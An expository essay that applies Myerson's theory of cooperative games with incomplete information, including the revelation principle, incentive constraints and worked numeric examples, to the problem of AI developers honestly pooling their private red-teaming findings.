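# Myerson's cooperative games with incomplete information as a model for honest pooling of AI red-teaming findings

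## Why developers keep red-teaming findings private, and the ideas needed to model it

A cooperative game with incomplete information is a mathematical model of a group whose members can make binding agreements and each know something relevant that the others do not. The economist Roger Myerson gave the theory its general form in 1984. The theory describes which agreements such a group can reach when every member needs a reason to tell the truth, and how the members might divide what they gain. Companies that build AI models are in roughly this position when they consider telling each other how their models fail.

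Developers learn much of what they know about their models' failures from red-teaming. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) describes red teams as professionals who look at a system as an adversary would, to find weaknesses the developer can fix. A red team testing a language model might look for a phrasing that gets past the model's training and draws out instructions for a weapon. Developers do much of this work in-house, so they often learn of a weakness before anyone else does. From here on, a *finding* is a weakness in an AI model, or evidence of one, that a developer discovered by its own red-teaming. A *pool* is a joint safety-testing agreement under which developers report findings and share tests and fixes.

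### What a developer gains and loses by sharing

A pool would be useful largely because models from different companies often fail in the same way. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls such weaknesses universal flaws, since a single one can affect many general-purpose systems. The paper surveys 12 channels for reporting AI flaws. Eight coordinate with other organisations in some form, but recipients do not pass reports on by default, so whoever discovers a universal flaw has to file it separately with each affected company. The survey mostly covers reports from outsiders rather than developers' own findings. But the paper also singles out developers for sharing little with one another, even though one company's flaws are obviously relevant to the others.

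Shared testing also helps because every developer's tests have gaps. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that red-teaming each other's models would expose blind spots that only one developer has, and that sharing incidents would keep developers from repeating each other's mistakes. The gain is probably largest when they contribute different things, such as when one has found a weakness and another already has a test or a fix for it.

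But a developer also has several reasons to keep its findings private. The most obvious, noted in the 2020 report *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, is that the harms of sharing an incident, such as bad publicity, fall on the organisation that shares it, while the benefits spread widely. Avin and colleagues add that damage to reputation deters a developer most when it cannot trust competitors to disclose similar incidents. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, warns that without protection from liability, companies may have strong reasons to suppress information about risk. Felstead points to antitrust law as a further deterrent, and thinks the possibility of a case may stop collaboration even where the worry has little legal basis.

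Rivals can also treat a report as evidence that its sender is ahead, because dangerous capabilities turn up more often in more advanced models. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that holds verifiable evidence of a hazard and decides whether to publish it, after which a rival either keeps its planned pace or accelerates. Publishing brings the laboratory a benefit b, because others fix the weakness and perhaps because someone pays a reward. Preparing the warning reduces the laboratory's payoff by k, and the rival's acceleration would reduce it by a further K. The laboratory therefore publishes only when k is no more than b − Kx, where x is the probability that a warning makes the rival accelerate. K is larger for a laboratory with a lead to lose, so advanced laboratories stay silent more often.

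An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Let b be 10, let k be uniformly distributed between 0 and 40, and suppose the rival's acceleration lowers an advanced laboratory's payoff by 16 and a less advanced one's by 4. Suppose also that 80% of the laboratories holding such evidence are advanced, and that the rival finds acceleration worthwhile only if it thinks the sender is at least 50% likely to be advanced. Under Ding's formulas, the rival then accelerates after half of all warnings, less advanced laboratories publish 20% of the time, and advanced ones publish 5% of the time. A reward for publishing that lifts b to 15 raises those publication rates to 30% and 7.5%, but it also leads the rival to accelerate after 75% of warnings.

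This argument is theoretical, and Ding is cautious about the evidence for it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, but the public record does not show whether that changed OpenAI's release schedule. Ding also models public warnings rather than confidential sharing. A confidential pool would reveal less to the public, but its members would be the rivals whose reactions a developer fears, so the motive to keep findings private would probably remain.

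### What a contract can fix

The free-riding part of the problem has a familiar structure. Suppose that sharing costs a developer 10 and is worth 25 to the other one. If both share, each comes out 15 ahead. But whatever the other does, each saves 10 by keeping quiet, so both keep quiet and gain nothing. That is the prediction of ordinary, non-cooperative game theory, where each player chooses its own actions and a promise counts only if keeping it is in the player's interest. (Repeated dealings can change the prediction.)

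Cooperative game theory assumes instead that players can sign a contract that some authority will enforce. If the two developers can do that, the free-riding problem in this example disappears, and they only have to settle which contract to sign and how to split the 30 it creates. The theory also considers coalitions, where a coalition is any subset of the players that can sign its own contract. With three developers, two could leave and pool their findings with each other, and what those two could achieve alone limits what the third can reasonably demand.

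Private information makes a contract to share every finding hard to enforce, because a developer that reports two minor weaknesses and withholds a serious third looks exactly like one that found only the two minor ones. Unless someone can check what each developer found, the contract can depend only on what the members choose to report. Myerson's theory covers this case, in which players can commit themselves to joint actions but each must still find it worthwhile to be truthful.

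### Types, priors and the three stages

Private knowledge is hard to model because a developer deciding what to reveal has to guess what its rival knows, what the rival guesses the developer knows, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, found a way around this regress. In his example, two firms compete on price, and neither knows the other's costs or finances, or how much the other has learned about it. Harsanyi treats the situation as if a lottery before the game had determined each firm's costs and what it has learned about its competitor. Each firm sees only its own draw, but both know the odds. Ignorance about the rules of the game then becomes ignorance about the result of a draw, which game theorists already knew how to handle.

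A player's *type* is everything it privately knows that matters to the game. For a developer, this is mainly its red-teaming findings. A developer that has seen its model fail badly under attack has a high-exposure type, and one that has seen only minor failures has a low-exposure type. The *prior* is the probability of each combination of types before any testing. Two developers might agree, for example, that a new model is equally likely to have serious failures or only minor ones. If they train their models by similar methods, a developer that finds a serious weakness in its own model should also raise its estimate of the chance that the other model has one.

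The assumption that everyone shares the same prior is demanding. The odds have to be *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. This difficulty has been recognized since the method began, and Harsanyi himself extended the theory to players whose beliefs fit no common lottery.

The timing of an agreement to pool findings matters a good deal. At the *ex ante* stage, before the red teams start work, no developer knows its own type. At the *interim* stage, each developer knows its own results but not the others'. At the *ex post* stage, everyone knows all the findings. In health insurance, for example, people who have not yet seen a doctor may happily agree to share the costs of any illness, but some will want to withdraw once they learn they are healthy. Developers test their models more or less continuously, so most negotiations over a pool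 would take place at the interim stage, which is also the stage Myerson's theory assumes. Forges and Serrano (2011) stress in their survey, *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information*, that players at this stage must also consider what they reveal just by proposing, accepting or refusing a particular deal.

### Mechanisms and the revelation principle

A *mechanism* is a rule that turns the players' reports into a joint decision, possibly by lottery. In a pool, each developer might send a sealed report to a neutral tester, under a contract that specifies, for every combination of reports, who contributes how much and who receives which tests and fixes. A lottery can discourage false reports. If claiming to have little at stake brings a risk of exclusion from the pool, a developer with a lot at stake has less reason to make that claim.

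Whether players report honestly depends on the rule, and a rule that looks fair can reward lying. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives a small example. A seller owns an object that is worth either 0 or 80 to him, and a potential buyer values it at either 20 or 100. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, proposes a price halfway between. Under this rule, a seller whose value is 0 will lie. If he is honest, he sells at 10 half the time and at 50 the other half, for an expected profit of 30. If he claims 80, he loses the sale when the buyer's value is 20 but sells at 90 when it is 100, for an expected profit of 45.

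The *revelation principle* is the result that, for any rule and any equilibrium of the players' behaviour under it, there is another rule that produces the same outcomes and under which honesty is an equilibrium. An equilibrium is a situation in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Even a procedure with several rounds of offers and bluffing therefore has no equilibrium outcome that a rule relying on honesty couldn't also produce. The proof uses a trusted mediator who asks every player for the truth, works out what each would have reported under the original rule, including any lies, feeds those reports into that rule and carries out the result. A player who could gain by deceiving the mediator could also have gained by changing strategy under the original rule, which is impossible in an equilibrium.

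For example, in one equilibrium of the halfway-price rule, each eager trader (a seller at 0 or a buyer at 100) poses as reluctant 60% of the time. Two eager traders then fail to trade only if both are posing, so they trade 64% of the time, while an eager and a reluctant trader do so 40% of the time. A mediator who promises the same odds of trade at the same average prices can get the traders to answer truthfully. An eager trader expects a profit of 18 either way.

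A designer needs to consider only the rules under which honesty is in each participant's interest, and inequalities describe those rules completely. In the trading example, Myerson shows that even the best such rule misses a mutually beneficial trade with probability 1/12. No haggling procedure can do better if both parties are free to walk away. Likewise, if no honest rule gets members of a pool to share their serious findings on terms they would accept, a cleverer negotiation will not do so either.

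That best rule also shows why the stage at which traders choose a rule matters. It gives a reluctant trader nothing and an eager one about 33, while another honest rule gives them 5 and 25. Traders who do not yet know their own values would choose the first rule because it averages 16.67 rather than 15, but a trader who already knows he is reluctant would choose the second.

The principle guarantees that honesty is an equilibrium, but there may be others; the halfway-price rule has three. The reports also have to stay sealed. Under Myerson's best rule, a seller at 0 who found out that the buyer was eager would make 50 by telling the truth and about 67 by posing as reluctant. A pool in which members see each other's reports before filing their own would have the same problem.

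### Where the theory comes from

Harsanyi's framework covered players who act separately. In *Information, efficiency, and the core of an economy*, Wilson (1978) extended the core, the set of agreements that no coalition can improve on by leaving, to economies in which people hold different information. In one version, a breakaway coalition can act only on what its members already commonly know. In the other, members can share any information they like. Forges and Serrano note that the first core is never empty under Wilson's assumptions, but the second may be. Neither version accounts for whether coalition members would tell each other the truth.

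That requirement entered bargaining theory with Myerson (1977), *Incentive Compatibility and the Bargaining Problem*, a discussion paper that became a journal article in 1979. Myerson was one of several economists who independently arrived at the revelation principle in those years; the Nobel Prize website credits the first version to Gibbard in 1973. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, then compared six definitions of efficiency, which differ in the stage at which they measure welfare and in whether they account for the need for honesty. They also found that players may unanimously reject a rule that is efficient in the relevant sense.

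Myerson completed this line of work with two papers in 1984. In *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, Myerson (1984) extended John Nash's two-player bargaining solution to players with private information and derived it from three axioms. The second paper covers any number of players and the coalitions among them, and its rule for dividing the gains, the M-solution, extends the Shapley value. This rule has weaker support than the two-person solution because, as Forges and Serrano point out, Myerson did not derive it from axioms. They also think the axiomatic approach in general gives much less clear answers once players negotiate with private information.

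All of these theorems are published, but searches up to December 2026 found no earlier paper that applies them to AI red-teaming. The closest is Ding's, in which each laboratory decides alone whether to disclose and signs no agreement. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) recommends tools from mechanism design for problems of private information among AI agents, not among the companies that build them. Although the mathematics has had decades of scrutiny, no one has scrutinized the choices that connect it to AI developers, such as what to count as a type and what a pool could actually enforce.

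## Writing the pooling problem as a game

To apply Myerson's theory to a pool, a designer has to write down who the players are, what each group of them could do together, what each player privately knows, how likely each combination of private facts is, and what every outcome is worth to everyone. In symbols, a cooperative game with incomplete information is

Γ = {N, D(S), Tᵢ, uᵢ, p}.

Here N is the set of players, D(S) is the set of joint decisions available to coalition S, Tᵢ is the set of player i's possible types, uᵢ is player i's payoff and p is the prior. The notation slightly simplifies that of Salamanca (2018), *A Generalization of the Harsanyi NTU Value to Games with Incomplete Information*. All of this is common knowledge, but each player's actual type is private.

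### Players

The developers that might join are players. A tester that must run the tests on a fixed budget, such as a government institute, is part of the rules, like the mediator who collects sealed reports. The tester is also a player if it is a company that can turn down the work or bargain over its fee. The agreement must then leave the company at least as well off as its outside option, and the company can ask for a share of the gains. If it could also profit from reporting false results, the designer would have to give it types of its own and an incentive to report them honestly.

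Customers and the public are usually not players because they don't sign the agreement, although a failure may hurt them most. Their losses count in the game only to the extent that they also hurt a developer, through lawsuits, lost sales or bad publicity. Terms that are efficient for the members may therefore be bad for everyone else.

### Joint decisions

Three players can form seven coalitions, counting each player alone, and six developers and one tester can form 127. For each coalition, the designer lists the decisions its members could carry out if they signed a contract with one another. Each decision specifies everything the contract covers, including who receives which tests and fixes, who contributes what, and who can read the reports.

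Contributions could take the form of money, staff, compute or data. Money is the easiest to model, because the recipient gets exactly what the giver gives up. Staff and compute may be worth more or less to the recipient than to the giver. Lending out a red team might lower one developer's payoff by 10 and raise another's by only 6, since the team would first have to learn an unfamiliar system. Data raise a different problem, because a developer that contributes records of successful attacks on its own model reveals part of its type, which makes the contribution a report as well.

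Myerson requires the lists of decisions to be superadditive. If R and S are coalitions with no member in common, then

D(R) × D(S) ⊆ D(R ∪ S),

which means that a merged coalition can do anything the two could have done side by side. This is a mild requirement, because two pools that merge could at worst carry on as before under a single contract. It gives a larger pool at least as many options, but doesn't guarantee that any of the new ones are better. The requirement would fail if, say, a regulator allowed two pools to merge only on condition that one of them stopped sharing something it had shared before.

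With complete information, a designer could skip the list of decisions and record only the payoffs each coalition can secure for its members. Forges and Serrano explain that this shortcut generally fails at the interim stage because what a coalition can achieve depends on how much its members tell one another, which can range from nothing to everything. Myerson's model therefore keeps the full list. An agreement for coalition S is a mechanism μ that assigns a probability to each decision in D(S) for every combination of reports its members might make. The players expect to carry out only the agreement that includes all of them, and the agreements of smaller coalitions serve only as threats.

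### Types and the prior

A type could be a count of findings, a measure of their severity, or the developer's exposure, meaning how much it stands to lose from the failures it has seen. A count is easy to report but often misleading. Ten ways to make a model swear matter less than one way to get weapon instructions out of it, and a developer could report one weakness as five findings by listing five prompts that exploit it. Severity is closer to what matters, but the developers would need a common scale, and a weakness that is serious for a company selling to hospitals may be trivial for one selling to game studios. Exposure is the simplest to work with mathematically because it directly affects payoffs, but it is the hardest to check because it depends on business plans and legal risks as well as test results.

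A type has to cover everything relevant that a player privately knows, so a count of weaknesses is enough only if two developers with the same count would value every decision alike. But adding detail quickly increases the number of possible lies to rule out. If the only types are high and low exposure, there are two possible lies. If there are ten known kinds of weakness and a developer may have found any combination of them, it has 1,024 possible types, and each could pretend to be any of the other 1,023, which makes more than a million possible lies.

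Once a player knows its own type, it uses the prior p to update its beliefs about the others' types. Suppose each of two developers has a 50% chance of finding a serious weakness, and there is a 40% chance that both do. A developer that finds one should then think it 80% likely (0.4/0.5) that the other has found one too. The designer could estimate these probabilities from earlier models, but a handful from each company is little evidence.

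Developers might also disagree about the probabilities. Salamanca points out that the model can handle this, because a player's choices depend only on probabilities multiplied by payoffs. Suppose one player thinks high exposure has a probability of 0.5, while everyone else thinks it is 0.8. The designer can assign that player the common prior of 0.8 and multiply its payoffs by 0.625 when exposure is high and by 2.5 when it is low, which leaves its choices unchanged. However, the adjusted payoffs are no longer in dollars, and everyone still has to know that player's original beliefs.

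### Payoffs and the effects of outsiders

A player's payoff uᵢ(d, t) depends on the decision d and on the whole combination of types t. What one developer gains from reading another's reports, for example, depends on what the other has found. Under a mechanism μ with honest reports, a player of type tᵢ can expect

Uᵢ(μ | tᵢ) = Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) μ(d | t) uᵢ(d, t),

where t₋ᵢ stands for the other players' types and the sum runs over all their possible types and all decisions. Take the developer that thinks it 80% likely that the other has found a serious weakness. If reading about a serious weakness is worth 50 to it and reading about a minor one is worth 5, it expects to gain 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 5 = 41 from an exchange of reports, before any contribution.

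*Orthogonal coalitions* is the assumption that a coalition's payoffs do not depend on what outsiders do. Formally, if a is any decision by coalition S, and b and b′ are any two decisions by the players outside it, then

uᵢ((a, b), t) = uᵢ((a, b′), t)

for every member i of S and every combination of types t. Barter is the standard example, since two people who swap goods need not care what anyone else swaps. As Forges and Serrano note, the assumption still allows the outsiders' information to matter. If an outsider knows of a weakness in a member's model, the member's prospects depend on the outsider's type even if the outsider does nothing.

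The assumption is doubtful for competing developers, because two that pool their fixes may win customers from a third, whose payoff then depends on a contract it did not sign. The assumption is still attractive because it lets a designer work out what a breakaway pool would earn without predicting how the developers outside it would respond.

### Where payoff figures could come from

Research on computer security is a good place to look for payoffs, because companies in that field have shared reports of breaches through joint centres for more than two decades. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that would each suffer a loss L in a breach. A firm spends x on its own security and also benefits from y, the part of the other firm's security work that the other shares. It chooses x to minimise

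P(x, y)L + x,

its expected loss plus its spending, where P is the probability of a breach. The value of joining is the amount by which sharing lowers this total.

The paper uses the example function P = 1/((x + 1)(y + 1)) for the probability of a breach. A firm with 900 at stake and no partner spends 29 and has a breach probability of 1/30, for a total cost of 59. If a partner shares work worth 3, the firm spends only 14, yet the probability falls to 1/60 and the total cost to 29. Joining therefore saves the firm 30. The function makes a little shared work implausibly effective, but a designer could follow the same steps with a more realistic one.

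In that case, sharing replaces some of the firm's own spending and still makes the firm safer. But if shared work is a perfect substitute for the firm's own, sharing only saves money. Two firms that would each spend 100 alone but share half their work would each spend about 67 and receive another 33 from the partner, leaving both exactly as secure as before. Gordon and colleagues also give an example in which sharing leads a firm to cut its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its breach probability rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is better off in all these cases, so a designer can't tell from payoffs alone whether a pool improves safety.

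Sharing never increases a firm's spending in this model, but that follows from the assumption that shared work never makes a firm's own spending more productive. The model also treats L as fixed whether or not the other firm suffers a breach, so it leaves out any gain from a rival's breach. Even without that gain, if each firm can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is for both to share nothing. A firm gets no direct benefit from what it gives away, and its partner responds by spending less, so the firm also receives less in return.

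*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a very different conclusion about spending, mainly because its model includes customers. Two competitors choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set prices. A firm gains demand from its own investment and from what its rival shares, because customers have more confidence in a firm that learns from others' breaches. It loses demand when its rival invests more and when the reports it has shared leak. Leaks are also a concern in practice. In January 2003 the security company NGSS cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, claiming that CERT had passed information about vulnerabilities to third parties.

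When one firm in this model shares more, the other's product becomes more attractive. The other firm then sells more, so further investment in security pays off over a larger volume. It can also raise its price, which lets the first firm raise its own. Sharing and investment therefore encourage each other, as long as investing in security doesn't take too many customers from the rival. The incentives are stronger for larger firms. They are also stronger for firms whose products are closer substitutes, because these firms gain the most from softer price competition. But if a firm's shared reports reduced demand for its rival's product, neither firm would share anything.

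Which model fits AI developers better depends partly on whether customers notice that a developer belongs to a pool. A bank choosing a model for customer service may well pay more for one whose developer belongs to a respected pool, whereas a student choosing a chatbot probably wouldn't know. It also depends on what the pool shares. A list of attack prompts could replace days of the recipient's own work, but a new testing method could make the recipient's red team more productive and so worth expanding. Both papers are theoretical, so they give a designer formulas rather than estimates. Part of the gain in Gal-Or and Ghose's model comes from higher prices, which someone designing a pool for the public shouldn't count as a benefit.

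### The cost of informing a rival

The designer also needs figures for the harm a report could do to its sender. In Ding's model of public warnings, the benefit b of a warning is the sender's loss in an accident times the resulting reduction in accident probability, plus any reward. The damage K from a rival's acceleration is the sender's lost business, plus its accident loss times the resulting increase in accident probability. A loss of 100, a reduction of 5 percentage points and a reward of 5 give the b of 10 used in the earlier example. The K of 16 for an advanced laboratory could consist of 14 in lost business and 2 from a 2-point rise in accident probability.

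Information about rivals can also make a race more dangerous for everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build a powerful AI system. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level.

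Suppose there are two teams, each of which considers the other's success as bad as a disaster, and let μ be 2. Under the paper's formulas, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's capability. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if each knows both. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead. But openness can also lower the risk. If the teams mind losing half as much and μ is 0.5, the risk is 50% when they know neither capability, 78% when each knows only its own, and 67% when each knows both.

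The information in this model concerns capability rather than weaknesses, so the result applies to a pool only as far as findings reveal how advanced a model is. A rival's reaction is also awkward to include in uᵢ(d, t), because it depends on what the rival comes to believe about the sender, and that depends on the whole agreement, not only on the decision reached. A pool could reduce the problem by having the tester keep reports sealed, so that rivals learn less. Or its contract could limit how fast members develop new models, which would make the rival's reaction part of the joint decision.

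### Two developers and a tester

A small example can illustrate most of the theory. It adapts a three-player game from de Clippel's *Values for Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information* (2002), in which a buyer privately knows what a good is worth to him and the seller has no use for it. Here the buyer becomes Developer 1, which has private findings about its own model, and the seller becomes Developer 2, which has tests and fixes it can share without losing anything.

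Developer 1 has low exposure with probability 0.2 and high exposure with probability 0.8. Joining the pool is worth 30 to it if its exposure is low and 90 if high. The formula from Gordon and colleagues could produce these figures: when a partner shares work worth 3, a developer with 900 at stake gains 30 and one with 8,100 at stake gains 90. Developer 2 has only one type, so it has no private information. A developer that stays out gets 0.

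In return for the tests and fixes, Developer 1 contributes between 0 and 90. This could be money, or staff time or compute worth as much to Developer 2 as it costs Developer 1. Since Myerson's model needs a finite list of decisions, de Clippel includes only the two extremes and represents every other payment as a lottery between them. For example, a contribution of 45 is a 50% chance of joining free and a 50% chance of joining for 90. The players care only about their average payoffs, so it makes no difference whether a pool tosses a coin or charges 45.

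The Tester is an outside body that can confirm Developer 1's report. It has no tests or fixes to offer, so it adds nothing to the total gain. But it allows a contract to tie the contribution to Developer 1's true exposure. This adds two decisions to the list, one that gives the whole gain to Developer 2 and one that gives it to the Tester.

| Joint decision | Developer 1, low exposure | Developer 1, high exposure | Developer 2 | Tester |
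|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer 1 joins free | 30 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer 1 joins for 90 | −60 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Tester confirms exposure; whole gain to Developer 2 | 0 | 0 | 30 if low, 90 if high | 0 |
| Tester confirms exposure; whole gain to Tester | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 if low, 90 if high |

The two developers can choose any of the first three decisions without the third player, but the last two need all three players. No other coalition can produce a gain, because Developer 1 needs the fixes and only Developer 2 has them. The coalitions are orthogonal, since a player left out of an agreement cannot change what the others get from it.

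If Developer 1 always joins, the total expected gain is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 90 = 78. Contributions only determine how the developers divide it. For example, if Developer 1 contributes 30 whatever its type, it gets 0 when its exposure is low and 60 when it is high, an average of 48, and Developer 2 gets the other 30. A rule that sometimes keeps Developer 1 out of the pool loses part of the 78.

The example omits leaks, a race between developers, harm to the public, and any loss to Developer 2 from helping a competitor. Only one player has private information, so the developers have no correlated findings to reason about. Including Developer 2's loss can change which agreement is best. If helping Developer 1 cost Developer 2 sales worth 40, admitting Developer 1 with low exposure would create a gain of only 30, and their combined payoff would be higher if Developer 1 stayed out.

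Another simplification is that Developer 1's findings are of no use to Developer 2. In a real pool they would often be useful, especially when both models share a weakness. Developer 2 might then pay for reports instead of charging for fixes, and Developer 1 could be tempted to exaggerate its findings. In the example, a developer with high exposure has more reason to understate its findings, because it would like to pay what a developer with low exposure pays.

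## Testing whether honest reporting can be made worthwhile

If nobody can check the reports, the agreement's terms must make honesty worthwhile. Developer 1 will admit to high exposure only if doing so leaves it at least as well off as claiming low exposure would. To test a proposed agreement, a designer works out what each type would get from every report it could make, then compares the payoff from honesty with the payoffs from lying and from staying out.

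### The incentive and participation constraints

Suppose a player of type tᵢ reports rᵢ while everyone else is honest. Under a mechanism μ it can expect

Uᵢ(μ, rᵢ | tᵢ) = Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) μ(d | rᵢ, t₋ᵢ) uᵢ(d, (tᵢ, t₋ᵢ)).

The report rᵢ appears only inside μ. A lie changes the pool's decision, but the player's beliefs and payoffs still depend on its true type. The *incentive constraint* is

Uᵢ(μ | tᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(μ, rᵢ | tᵢ)

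for every player i, every true type tᵢ and every possible report rᵢ. In words, no type can gain by reporting another type when the others are honest. The *participation constraint* is

Uᵢ(μ | tᵢ) ≥ wᵢ(tᵢ),

where wᵢ(tᵢ) is the player's outside option. It means that every type does at least as well inside the pool as outside it.

Both constraints apply to a player's average payoff over what the other players might have found. If a developer pays 10 for reports that are equally likely to be worth 30 or nothing, it expects to gain 5, so it passes the participation test even though it will sometimes lose 10.

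The pool must also be able to fund its payments. *On the Values of Bayesian Cooperative Games with Sidepayments* (Salamanca, 2018) requires that the players' net receipts never sum to more than zero, whatever their types. A pool with a reserve fund could use a looser rule that requires payments to balance only on average.

### How honesty limits the division of the gain

In the running example, suppose the pool charges Developer 1 what joining is worth to it, which is 30 if its exposure is low and 90 if it is high. If Developer 1 reported honestly, Developer 2 would receive the whole expected gain of 78. But these terms fail the incentive constraint, because a Developer 1 with high exposure gains nothing by reporting it and gains 60 by claiming low exposure and paying 30 for something worth 90.

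The pool could make the lie less attractive by admitting a developer that reports low exposure only with probability q. Suppose it pays 30 if it gets in, so that a developer with low exposure neither gains nor loses. A developer with high exposure could then gain 60q by lying. Honest terms must leave it at least that much, so they can charge it at most 90 − 60q. Developer 2 can therefore expect at most

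0.2 × 30q + 0.8 × (90 − 60q) = 72 − 42q,

while the total gain is 72 + 6q. Admitting low exposure more often adds a little to the total and takes much more away from Developer 2.

At q = 1 these become the *single-price terms*, under which anyone may join for a contribution of 30, whatever it reports. Nobody has a reason to lie, and the developers realise all 78, but Developer 2 gets only 30 of it. It can't get more under any honest terms that always admit both types. Such terms must require the same contribution from both, since otherwise both would make the report that requires the smaller contribution, and the low-exposure type won't contribute more than 30.

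Honest reporting is therefore possible here, but it restricts how the developers can divide the gain. If Developer 2 insisted on half of the 78, the pool would have to turn Developer 1 away in about 21% of the cases where its exposure was low, and the total would fall to about 76.7. Developer 2 would do best by charging 90 and never admitting Developer 1 when its exposure was low, which would bring Developer 2 72. If low exposure were more than two-thirds likely, however, Developer 2 would do best with the single price of 30.

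### Paying the developer that found the weakness

A pool can also pay for findings. Suppose one of three developers finds a weakness that all their models share. Revealing it would cost the finder 12, perhaps through bad publicity, and would be worth 10 to each of the other two. Without payment, the finder keeps quiet, as the others would in its position, so nobody shares anything. If each recipient pays the finder 7, the finder nets 2 and each recipient nets 3. Any payment between 6 and 10 from each recipient would leave all three better off.

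These terms reward disclosure, but a developer with no finding could make one up and collect 14, so the recipients would have to reproduce the weakness before paying. The terms can also fail if revealing the weakness might cost 18 instead of 12 and only the finder knows which. With contributions of 7, a finder facing the higher cost would stay silent, although sharing would still create a gain of 2. Contributions of 9 would bring out the finding in both cases, but would leave each recipient a gain of only 1. As with the single price of 30, the terms have to be good enough for the type that is hardest to persuade.

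### Payments that always balance

In the examples so far, only one developer has had private information. In Myerson's trading example from the Nobel lecture, both sides have it. The seller's value of 0 or 80 becomes the cost of sharing a fix, and the buyer's value of 20 or 100 becomes the fix's worth to another developer, again with even odds. Sharing is worthwhile unless the cost is 80 and the worth is 20, and a policy of sharing whenever it is worthwhile has an expected gain of 35.

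D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), found payments that make honesty worthwhile in such cases without any outside money. Let gᵢ(rᵢ) be the total payoff that the other players can expect from the pool's decision when player i reports rᵢ and they are honest. Player i then receives

gᵢ(rᵢ) − (1/(n − 1)) Σ gⱼ(rⱼ),

where n is the number of players and the sum runs over the others. Each player is paid the expected benefit of its report to everyone else, and the others fund the payment equally, so the payments always sum to zero. A player's own payoff plus gᵢ is the group's expected payoff. Since the pool chooses whatever is best for the group according to the reports, a false report could only lower that total.

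In the example, g for the owner of the fix is 60 if it reports a cost of 0 and 50 if it reports 80. For the recipient, g is 0 if it reports a value of 20 and −40 if it reports 100. Both then do best by reporting honestly, and they share the fix whenever its value exceeds its cost. But a recipient that values the fix at 20 would refuse to join, because it pays 55 on average and gets the fix only half the time, for an expected loss of 45. The owner could cover that loss with a fixed refund of 45, but an owner with a cost of 80 expects to gain only 30, so it would then refuse instead.

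Different payments wouldn't solve the problem. If the developers share whenever it is worthwhile, an owner with a cost of 80 shares half the time. An owner with no cost could claim a cost of 80 and end up 40 better off on average than an owner that really has that cost, so the terms must give it at least that advantage for reporting honestly. By the same reasoning, a recipient with a value of 100 must end up at least 40 better off than one with a value of 20. If nobody may lose, the two developers must gain at least 20 each on average, or 40 together, but sharing creates an average gain of only 35.

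The difficulty disappears if the owner and recipient sign before they know their own figures. Under the original payments, the owner expects 55 and the recipient expects −20, so both would accept if the owner also paid the recipient a fixed 30. D'Aspremont, Bhattacharya and Gérard-Varet (1998), in *Knowledge as a public good*, reach a similar result for research joint ventures. Members can hide knowledge but can't exaggerate it, and they then choose in private how hard to work. Under the paper's assumptions, a contract for dividing the proceeds can secure both full disclosure and the right amount of effort. But when every firm's knowledge adds something, the contract guarantees firms an expected gain only before they learn what they know. A pool could therefore sign up members before they red-team their next models, although a developer with a long record of earlier findings would still know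 a good deal about its type.

These payments also require that a player's beliefs about the others do not depend on its own type. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet found a weaker condition that is enough when there are finitely many types, but neither condition guarantees that every player will want to join.

### When both sides can refuse

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that the conflict between honesty, voluntary participation and full efficiency is general. In their model, one party owns something the other may want, and each knows only its own valuation. The valuations are independent and can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges, and both parties care only about their expected gains. Under these conditions, no agreement that gives both parties reason to be honest and lets either refuse can ensure that every worthwhile exchange happens,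 unless an outsider adds money.

The loss from requiring honest reporting can be moderate. Suppose the cost of sharing a fix and the value of receiving it are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The best honest agreement shares the fix only if its value exceeds its cost by at least 25. The expected gain is then about 14.1, compared with 16.7 if the developers shared whenever the value exceeded the cost (9/64 and 1/6 on a scale from 0 to 1). The agreement misses 44% of worthwhile exchanges but loses only 16% of the gain, because the exchanges it misses are those with the smallest gains.

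The halfway-price rule described earlier achieves this result. In one equilibrium, the owner asks for 25 plus two-thirds of its cost, and the recipient bids 8.3 plus two-thirds of its value. An owner with a cost of 30 asks for 45, and a recipient with a value of 60 bids 48.3, so they exchange at about 46.7. If the cost were 40, the owner would ask for 51.7, which is more than the bid, so they would not exchange and would miss a gain of 20.

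An outsider could remove the loss with a subsidy, but in this case it would have to pay at least 16.7, as much as the whole expected gain. A commercial tester that controlled the exchange and maximised its own profit would increase the loss. As Myerson and Satterthwaite show, it would allow an exchange only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 50, which cuts the expected gain to 8.3. That is a reason to run a pool's exchange through a body that doesn't profit from it.

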